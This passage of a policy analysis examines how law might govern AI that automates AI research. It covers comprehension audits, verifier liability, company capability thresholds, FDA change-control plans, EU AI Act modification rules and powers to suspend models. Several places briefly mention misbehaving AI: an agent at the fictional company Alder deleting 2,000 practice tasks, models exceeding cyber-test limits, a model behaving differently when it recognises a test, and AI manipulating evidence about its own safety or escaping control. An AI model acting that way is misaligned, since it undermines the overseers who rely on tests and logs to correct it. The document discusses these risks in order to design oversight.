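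5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the company can appeal to a review board. After a failure, it must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until staff show that they understand it. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything.
6. The auditors report trends to the company's leaders and adjust their standards.

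Each important aspect of the design, code and research process must have at least one person who understands it thoroughly. This does not require anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully do so. Failures must not affect anyone's performance review, which makes engineers less likely to become scapegoats for workloads their managers set.

If a fraction $f$ of all the work would fail, the probability that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

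$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ at 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, but with $f$ at 5%, they give only a 58% chance. The method is therefore good at detecting a company that has broadly lost track of its research, but it is likely to miss a single bad change. The engineer at Alder who spent 15 seconds on the deletion of 2,000 practice tasks would very probably fail an audit. But if Alder completed 500 pieces of work that quarter and the auditors chose 17 at random, they would have only a 3.4% chance of choosing that deletion.

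Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a frontier developer, but Bodkin and colleagues studied human review in public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on code with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other code. People are giving each line less attention, possibly because reviewers have become careless. But regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, which alone would have cut the rate to about 35% if the number of comments had stayed the same.

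Comments are an indirect measure of understanding, and public projects differ from company research. The paper also cites randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. These experiments measure something closer to what the audits would test, but a beginner learning a library is in a different position from an expert directing research.

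The proposed pilot would run 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. If the auditors found no gaps, either staff understood their work or the questions could have been too easy. The pilot could help distinguish these explanations by also questioning some people about work they had no part in. If they passed too, passing would not show that staff understood their work. The pilot seems well worth running because it takes so little time, and neither Anthropic's pledge nor OpenAI's includes one.

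### Scarce auditors and wider access

Someone who knows enough to question Anthropic's researchers about a training method could probably earn more working for Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues describe the field of qualified verification organisations as new and small, and most of these organisations depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. Independence rules shrink the pool of evaluators further because many people with the right experience have recently worked at a developer.

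The shortage could considerably delay the FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a verification organisation, which begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the act passed on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules took the full 180 days, and the first licence followed six months later, very large developers would have until about the start of 2029 to hire an organisation. The first report could come as late as that summer. If no organisation ever qualified, the duty would never begin. The bill requires a yearly government report on the market, which would at least make the shortage visible.

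Wider access also creates risks. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of cyber tests. Some such tests lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Each evaluator's account also gives thieves another possible route to the model's weights.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on the premises. Limits on a licensed verification organisation must be narrowly tailored, and its report must describe any significant ones. It seems right to restrict what evaluators can take away more than what they can look at. These restrictions protect secrets better than they contain models, though, since OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

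### A shield for verifiers

The bill also protects licensed verification organisations from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they have assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an organisation knowingly approved an unsafe model that then did $2 billion in damage without hurting anyone, the owners of the damaged property couldn't sue the organisation. They could still sue the developer, which gets no such protection.

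The case for a shield is that a firm earning $20 million a year can't bear the risk of a $50 billion claim, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Good organisations might stay out of the market, which would make the shortage worse. The shield's supporters can also point to the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the organisation verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. For a firm with three clients, losing its licence would probably mean closure.

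But an official may hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence when only two or three verifiers are licensed, since the developers who relied on it would have nobody to assess them. Capped liability would keep some pressure on verifiers without exposing them to unlimited claims. If careless verifiers were liable for up to ten times their annual fee from the developer concerned, a $5 million annual fee would carry a maximum liability of $50 million, which an insurer could plausibly cover.

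## Capability thresholds for automated AI research

To judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, a verifier needs to know which abilities they should contain. Frontier developers address this with capability thresholds. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and states which stricter safeguards it will add if a model has it. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, called these promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 report.

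Weapons are the easiest case for a capability threshold because testers can give a model relevant tasks and see how far it gets. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science education make and use biological or chemical weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons.

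The method suits the proportionality test because it imposes strict safeguards, and the burden they bring, only when a model becomes dangerous. People who disagree about how soon that will happen can still agree on what to do when it does. But the company has to notice the danger in time. Anthropic's first policy set a fixed sixfold safety margin so that tests would reveal a dangerous ability well before training reached the scale that produced it. The company dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because, as Anthropic (2026) explains, its techniques couldn't support confident predictions of that kind.

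Capability thresholds are poorly suited to automated AI research because no test of a single model can show that a company's research has sped up. The harm is also indirect. Anthropic mainly worries that faster AI research would very quickly bring all the other dangers, including weapons.

### The thresholds at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) each have a lower and a higher threshold for automated research. Anthropic's policy has one threshold, which the company can reach in two ways.

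| Threshold | What counts | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress has doubled and automation is plausibly a substantial reason | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, expert attacks on its own safeguards, and published risk reports with outside review |
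| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A research agent surpasses human scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
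| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security still, and the same review |

A company that doubled its pace would meet the main part of Anthropic's test but fall far short of OpenAI's "Critical" level. Google DeepMind's definition of its lower threshold no longer specifies a factor of 2, so Google DeepMind would decide whether the company had crossed it.

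OpenAI's halt is the strictest consequence in the table, but it may come too late. A company working at five times the old pace for four months would make twenty months of ordinary progress before it had to stop and work out which safeguards it needed. Anthropic's threshold takes effect earlier, but its requirements are less strict.

The second route to Anthropic's threshold, the pace of progress, matters because research may speed up greatly before AI can replace researchers. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing this possibility.

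### From a promise to pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, paired each level of capability with the safeguards the company thought would keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't provide those safeguards. The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two. The lower one covered models that could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one covered a dramatic acceleration in progress.

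On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that saying so with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case about how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful aims of its own. Two weeks after the determination, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the whole scheme and dropped the unconditional promise to pause.

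Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

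The current policy still promises a delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model over the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

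Anthropic may also pause in any other situation, but it has no duty to. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In 2023 Anthropic had to stop if safeguards were missing, but now it may continue by default when it lacks information about competitors.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on his post replied that, in almost every conversation, employees had told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

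In 2023 Anthropic promised that before training models at one safety level, it would define the next level, including the tests that would warn of it. Obsolete found that the company released Claude Opus 4 without publishing those tests. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

Karnofsky is right about the text, and the competition argument is serious. But outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that a company can withdraw as soon as it becomes burdensome, and some employees seem to have encouraged them to rely on it.

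### What Anthropic told investors

A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement, and investors can sue if it is materially misleading. Anthropic filed three versions within about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared what they disclosed about its research:

1. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
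2. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
3. On 10 November, it announced that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

The third version also set the price range for the shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the determination concerns future models.

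Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public seems to have learned the news through an investor-protection law, before any AI safety law required its disclosure. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that, in the 2 November version, Anthropic also disclosed that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and was considering changing its policy to keep people in control.

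Outsiders can't check the determination because Anthropic didn't identify the future models, the acceleration it expects from them or the date, and it withheld its forecasts from METR's published study. The secrecy would be more worrying if the company had used those forecasts to claim that it was safely below the threshold. A regulator would still want to see the forecasts, if only to learn how much time is left.

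### Has the pace doubled?

The threshold in version 3.4 requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Anthropic must compare this rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

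Doubling the rate of progress means making two ordinary years of progress in one. If an ordinary year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at twice the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic uses this example and warns that doubling researchers' productivity needn't double the rate of progress.

Let $R$ be METR's estimate of the overall pace, 1.9 times the old one, and let $s$ be AI's share of the increase, which METR guessed at 80%. The AI-caused rate, meaning the old pace plus only AI's part of the gain, is

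$$A = 1 + s(R-1) = 1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72.$$

The policy doesn't ask for this number to reach 2. Its first comparison is with the pace that Anthropic would have today without AI, which on these figures is

$$N = 1 + (1-s)(R-1) = 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 1.18.$$

The current pace is therefore $1.9 / 1.18$, or about 1.61 times what it would be without AI. The table repeats both calculations for the ends of METR's interval and for a smaller AI share.

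| Measure | AI's share of the gain | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pace, $R$ | Not needed | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.80 |
| AI-caused rate, $A$ | 80% | 1.40 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Pace compared with no AI, $R/N$ | 80% | 1.36 | 1.61 | 2.06 |
| AI-caused rate, $A$ | 50% | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| Pace compared with no AI, $R/N$ | 50% | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.47 |

The central estimate is below 2 on every line. At the high end, the result depends on how much credit AI is given. At 80%, the pace passes both of the policy's comparisons, one of them narrowly, but at 50% it fails the first. If "the rate we'd expect" is read as simply the old trend, the top line applies instead, and the credit given to AI matters only for the looser question of whether automation was a substantial cause.

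The earlier period chosen for comparison also matters. METR compared the current pace with an average. If Anthropic's fastest three generations without much AI help improved 20% faster than that average, the overall pace would have to reach 2.4 times the average to meet the threshold.

People who have seen much of the evidence also disagree. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". After reading a later report by her METR colleagues, Ajeya Cotra wrote in a post that thezvi quotes that she thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

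The word "expect" helps explain Anthropic's determination. The estimated pace had already risen as newer models entered the calculation, so it is reasonable to expect a figure of 2 or more from the next ones. A rule that required observed results would have left the company below its threshold for at least a few more months while research continued.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The company ruled out that reading in April, and on 8 July it also ruled out the case where AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing. There are decent reasons for both changes, and the company published them, but both make the threshold harder to cross. On the productivity reading,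 the staff polls, with an average of about 12, would have put Anthropic far over it, though they are weak evidence.

### What crossing the threshold led to

The determination commits Anthropic to the measures in the table above, which are mostly projects and reports. One was already complete. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October, about three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters and compared it with outside hackers who look for such weaknesses for rewards. The system protects against misuse by customers and has little to do with how research agents behave.

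The most relevant measure for RSI is Anthropic's plan for an "eyes on everything" state. The company would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and unsuitable training data. At Alder, the fictional market leader, such a log would have recorded the agent's deletion of 2,000 practice tasks, but the AI searching it would also have had to recognise the deletion as a problem.

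Anthropic must get outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model over the threshold. The reviewers see nearly all of the report and may publicly disagree with it. But because the November determination concerned future models, Anthropic could argue that this duty starts only when a report covers one of those models.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole at this point. It says developers should be able to withstand attacks by well-resourced states and prevent even their own chief executives from misusing models. They should also consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations on its own.

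The policy did not clearly require Anthropic to stop, because that requirement would depend on clear evidence that no competitor was close. Even so, on 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

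Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a more capable model and letting staff use it to improve other models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Safety work could begin as soon as the company approved a model for internal use. That answers the objection that a compulsory delay would hold back safety research, but someone would have to decide which work counts as safety. For example, a better method for checking an agent's code may also be better for training the agent.

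The six-week delay slightly weakens the case for dropping the old pledge. Anthropic evidently believes it can wait that long, so it could presumably have kept a promise to pause for a limited time. An open-ended pause would be much harder to sustain against competitors, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants.

### Which laws make the thresholds binding

The three state laws require large developers to follow their published frameworks, which can make a voluntary threshold enforceable. But under the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, a faster research programme counts only if it foreseeably leads to one of the listed harms. A developer could probably comply with the laws without having any threshold for automated research.

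Anthropic keeps its scaling policy separate from its SB 53 compliance framework, which would make the November determination harder for a prosecutor to use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they aren't commitments the attorney general can enforce.

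The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and to decide whether the risk is acceptable before going further. In doing so, they must consider the model's ability to automate AI research. But each company chooses its own levels. If the FRONTIER Act passed, a verification organisation could conclude that a very large developer had set its thresholds too high or left them too vague.

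Legislators could instead write a "red line" into law, a level of automation that no company may cross without meeting fixed conditions. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group was split on red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use, and a red line that applied only at release would not cover those systems.

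The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured, so opinions may have shifted. The split is still informative because most of those interviewed took the danger seriously, so doubts about red lines can't come only from people who dismiss it. Anthropic's months of redrafting suggest one good reason for doubt. The company needed several attempts to define the threshold even with full access to its own data, and a legislature would be slower to correct a mistake and find it harder.

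Companies that define the threshold themselves can change the definition as they get close to meeting it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No outsider has to agree to the change, and the public might not see the new text until the day it takes effect.

A developer that changed a threshold could be required to notify the regulator and, for the next 90 days, assess its models under both versions and apply whichever required the stricter safeguards. Companies could then improve their definitions but would still be bound by the old ones during that period. This would require little more than a second calculation on the same data, unless the two versions gave different results, and the regulator would most want to know about those cases. Had the rule applied to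 Anthropic's change of 8 July, the earlier wording would have stayed in force until early October, and the company would have had to assess its July models under both versions.

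## Approving changes to systems that keep learning

A company that assesses its July models under two versions of a threshold still learns only what those models could do in July. Regulators of ordinary products have the same difficulty, because an approval covers a product as the manufacturer tested it. A hip implant stays the same after approval, but software that learns from new data can behave differently a month later. The evidence behind the approval then no longer describes the product in use.

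In both the United States and the European Union, a manufacturer can describe future changes in advance and have them covered by the assessment of the product. This is a middle course between requiring a new application for every change, which would be slow and would delay even corrections, and approving the product once and ignoring later changes. It is the most developed legal method for approving a technology that keeps changing, so it is a natural candidate for AI that builds its own successors.

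### The American plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires medical device manufacturers to make a further submission when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The alternative is a predetermined change control plan, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces to a 2019 FDA proposal that Congress put into law in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

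The current guidance on these plans dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It replaced the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which explains the method in detail. In the FDA's current edition (2025), a plan still has the same three parts:

1. **The changes.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining the software on new data to reduce false alarms. It states how often it expects to make them, whether every device will get the same update, and whether a person or the software itself will carry it out.
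2. **The method.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and tell users. It keeps the test data separate from the training data and sets the pass mark beforehand. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release that version.
3. **The effects.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how one change could affect another, and assesses all of them together.

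The 2024 edition also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original device. The comparison with the original keeps small losses from adding up. Suppose the software finds 90% of cases and each update may lose up to 2 percentage points compared with the version before it. After ten updates, it could find only 70%. If every version must stay within 2 points of the original, it can never fall below 88%.

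A plan can't change what the device is for, and the FDA expects that most changes to the conditions or patients the device covers can't be made under a plan either. Rewriting the plan generally requires a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device usually becomes unlawful to sell across state lines, and the FDA may seize it or ask a court for an injunction. The agency will consider plans that let software update itself without anyone approving each change, but it regards them as more complex and suggests limiting how far the updates can go.

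In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains an alarm for intensive-care patients to detect more cases of patients becoming unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to add that claim, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the current edition also has example scenarios and a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission.

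Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on research by Patryk Dabek of the Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues. Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. Of those plans, 72% included a list of changes, a method, an impact assessment and arrangements for notifying users. The researchers call the low number a missed opportunity and suspect that manufacturers face unidentified barriers. They may be right, but many devices probably never learn after sale and so have little need for a plan. The count doesn't distinguish manufacturers that didn't need a plan from those that tried to write one and gave up.

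### The European rule on substantial modification

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3, a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. After a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new assessment.

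According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. The provider must describe these changes in its technical documentation and explain how the system will continue to comply.

This is less demanding than the American method in one important way. The FDA reviews every change control plan before authorising it, whereas under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including recruitment software, carry out their own conformity assessments. Such a provider could therefore write a generous plan for future changes and approve it itself.

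Article 15(4) adds a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later operation. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk of these loops or reduce it as far as possible, and deal with any that remain.

None of these rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

- From 2 December 2027, they apply to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment.
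- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices. Until then, changes to medical devices are a matter for the EU's separate medical device rules.

A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. This spares manufacturers from reassessing old products but gives them a reason to put off improvements. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product laws protect people equally well, and it may then limit parts of the AI Act for those products. The articles it may limit include Article 15, which contains the rule on feedback loops, but not Article 43, which contains the rule on new assessments.

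### When a modifier becomes the provider

Both methods depend on the product having a fairly stable purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the intended purpose and risk category of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to determine. A customer may also put a system to a high-risk use that its provider never planned.

For general-purpose models, which have separate duties under the Act, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 base the test on computation instead of purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The Commission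 describes this as an indicative criterion, so it can still consider the circumstances.

For a model that took 2×10²⁶ FLOP to train, the limit is about 6.7×10²⁵. A start-up that adds 10²³ FLOP has used 0.05% of the original amount, far below the limit. This spares thousands of small companies from producing reports on models they barely changed. But a little extra training can remove a model's refusals, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider.

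The test also has little bearing on RSI, because it concerns companies that modify other companies' models. A developer that keeps training its own model is already the provider, so the more relevant rule is the duty in the Code of Practice to update its model report after a material change.

### A device that retrains and then learns a new disease

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices reads chest X-rays and moves those that probably show a misplaced feeding tube to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on new data and make it work with more X-ray machines. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the software on images from twelve new hospitals, then uses the same images to teach it to recognise pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

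The table assumes that the device first went on sale in the EU after 2 August 2028 and that its conformity assessment covered the same plan.

| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains on the new hospitals' X-rays, follows the plan and passes the tests | Covered, and the manufacturer keeps a record | Covered by the exemption |
| Does the same, but uses a different method to decide which tubes are misplaced | New submission | New assessment if compliance may be affected |
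| Retrains, but misses the planned pass mark | No release under the plan | The exemption probably doesn't apply |
| Extends a device for adults to children | New submission | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |
| Adds pneumothorax | New submission | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

In the FDA's example, the software detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, but the manufacturer still needs a new submission. That seems right, because missing a collapsed lung harms a patient differently from missing a misplaced tube, so accuracy that is good enough for one may not be good enough for the other.

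Even the retraining that the plan covers could create a feedback loop that makes the software worse. Suppose 1,000 patients have misplaced tubes, and the software flags 900 of them, which radiologists confirm. The other 100 X-rays stay at the back of the queue, where tired radiologists find only 80 of the misplaced tubes. The remaining 20 enter the next training set as examples of correct placement, so the next version learns to overlook similar cases. The records also overstate the software's detection rate as 92% (900 of 980 known cases), when it is 90% (900 of 1,000).

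To break the loop, the manufacturer could have specialists label a random sample of X-rays without seeing the software's output. Article 15(4) requires a measure of this kind but lets the provider choose which one. The FDA would look for the measure where the plan explains how experts decide the correct answer.

### Could a plan cover AI that builds AI?

To use a change control plan, a developer must be able to describe changes before making them and set tests before seeing the results. Some automated AI research meets both conditions.

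| What a research agent does | Can the developer describe it beforehand? | Can the developer set the test beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites training code to run faster | Yes | Yes, because old and new code should give matching results |
| Adjusts training settings within fixed limits | Yes | Mostly, using the existing tests of capability and behaviour |
| Filters training data | The filtering rule, but not every deletion | Only for behaviour that people know might change |
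| Invents a new training method | No | Only for abilities that people already expect |
| Trains a much more capable successor | Only in outline | Only for abilities that people already expect |

A plan could therefore cover much of the routine engineering. A person could read the plan once and then check a sample of the changes made under it, instead of approving every change. Suppose Alder, the invented market leader, has agents that make 1,000 changes a week. If 95% fit the plan, the other 50 need separate review. At one working day each, that takes ten full-time reviewers. If only 60% fit, it takes 80 reviewers.

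The changes left over would probably include the most important ones. A company uses research agents partly in the hope that they will find methods nobody has thought of, and it can't list those in advance for approval. The Code of Practice already has signatories describe the techniques they plan to use over the next six months, which resembles the first part of an FDA plan, but they can only describe techniques they know about.

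New abilities also pose a difficulty. The maker of the intensive-care alarm needed a new submission because it wanted to advertise what its software had learned to do. An alarm's unadvertised ability to make predictions is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a research model that has unexpectedly learned to break into computers is dangerous whether or not its developer mentions it. The rule for AI research would therefore have to depend on a model's abilities rather than its developer's claims.

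Better performance is also usually welcome in a medical device, so the FDA's pass marks mostly set a minimum. A large improvement may be dangerous in a model that builds its successor, so a plan for AI research would need a maximum as well. For example, the plan could stop applying if a new model scored more than 10 points above a fixed earlier model on a test of unsupervised research. The developer would then have to complete a full assessment before staff used the new model. The earlier model has to stay fixed for the same reason that the FDA compares updates with the original device. If each model only had to stay within 10 points of the one before, five successive models could gain 50 points without leaving the plan.

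Limiting each model's ability would still not limit the pace of research. Code that trains models 25% faster with identical results would pass any sensible test, and the developer could then run a quarter more experiments on the same chips. A plan would have to be combined with reporting on computation and the pace of research, which no American law yet requires.

The tests would need protection too. A plan that let agents remove "faulty data" would have allowed the deletion of Alder's 2,000 practice tasks. If the plan had also required a separate review before an agent removed every task of a particular kind, the deletion would have gone to review, even if nobody had foreseen which kind would be removed. An outside evaluator should also hold some of the tests, so that an agent can't train its successor on the answers. Withholding tests wouldn't help if the successor recognised that it was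 being tested and behaved differently.

The American method also depends on the FDA's power to refuse a device and to act against a manufacturer that ignores its plan. Frontier developers in the United States and the EU don't need approval before they use a new model, so regulators have no approval to attach such a plan to. A large developer could make a plan binding under state law by including it in its safety framework, but it could rewrite the plan when an agent found a better option.

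## Powers to suspend, shut down or ban

A regulator that can't refuse a new model needs another way to stop a dangerous one. The table lists six powers to do this, roughly from narrowest to broadest. Only the European one is in force.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, near-term risk of a catastrophe | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Not public | Not public | Not public |
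| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | Hearing in the department, then a federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | None stated | No limit stated | Reconsideration, and a federal appeals court |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | None stated | No limit stated | EU courts |
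| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system meets the definition of superintelligence | Congress, with a new agency to enforce the ban | Not in the sponsors' summary | Permanent, plus a temporary pause | Not in the sponsors' summary |
| Human Control Over AI Act | AI that can improve itself without people | Congress, with a new agency | No bill yet | Until federal safeguards exist | No bill yet |

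The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. PolicyRisk lists the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, as in committee. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September, and Crowell & Moring report that they introduced it in both houses that month. Rep. Ro Khanna was still planning the Human Control Over AI Act in mid-November.

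### Asking a judge

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress. Only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.

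Requiring a court order protects developers from political abuse, since an official couldn't close a company on their own authority because it had annoyed the government. Federal judges can also act quickly, granting temporary restraining orders within hours. Proving the danger would be harder. Most of the evidence would be inside the company, and a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe probably won't cause one. Whether a judge could halt that model would depend on how likely a harm must be to count as a foreseeable risk.

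Anthropic has an interest in making it hard to stop its own models, but parts of its approach are stricter than the FRONTIER Act. The June framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Birch, the invented research company, spends about $1.3 billion a year, so it would be covered even with no revenue.

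### An order from the Secretary of Commerce

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, or its use or release, without going to court first. The process has four stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and serves a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
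2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order. This lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.
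4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

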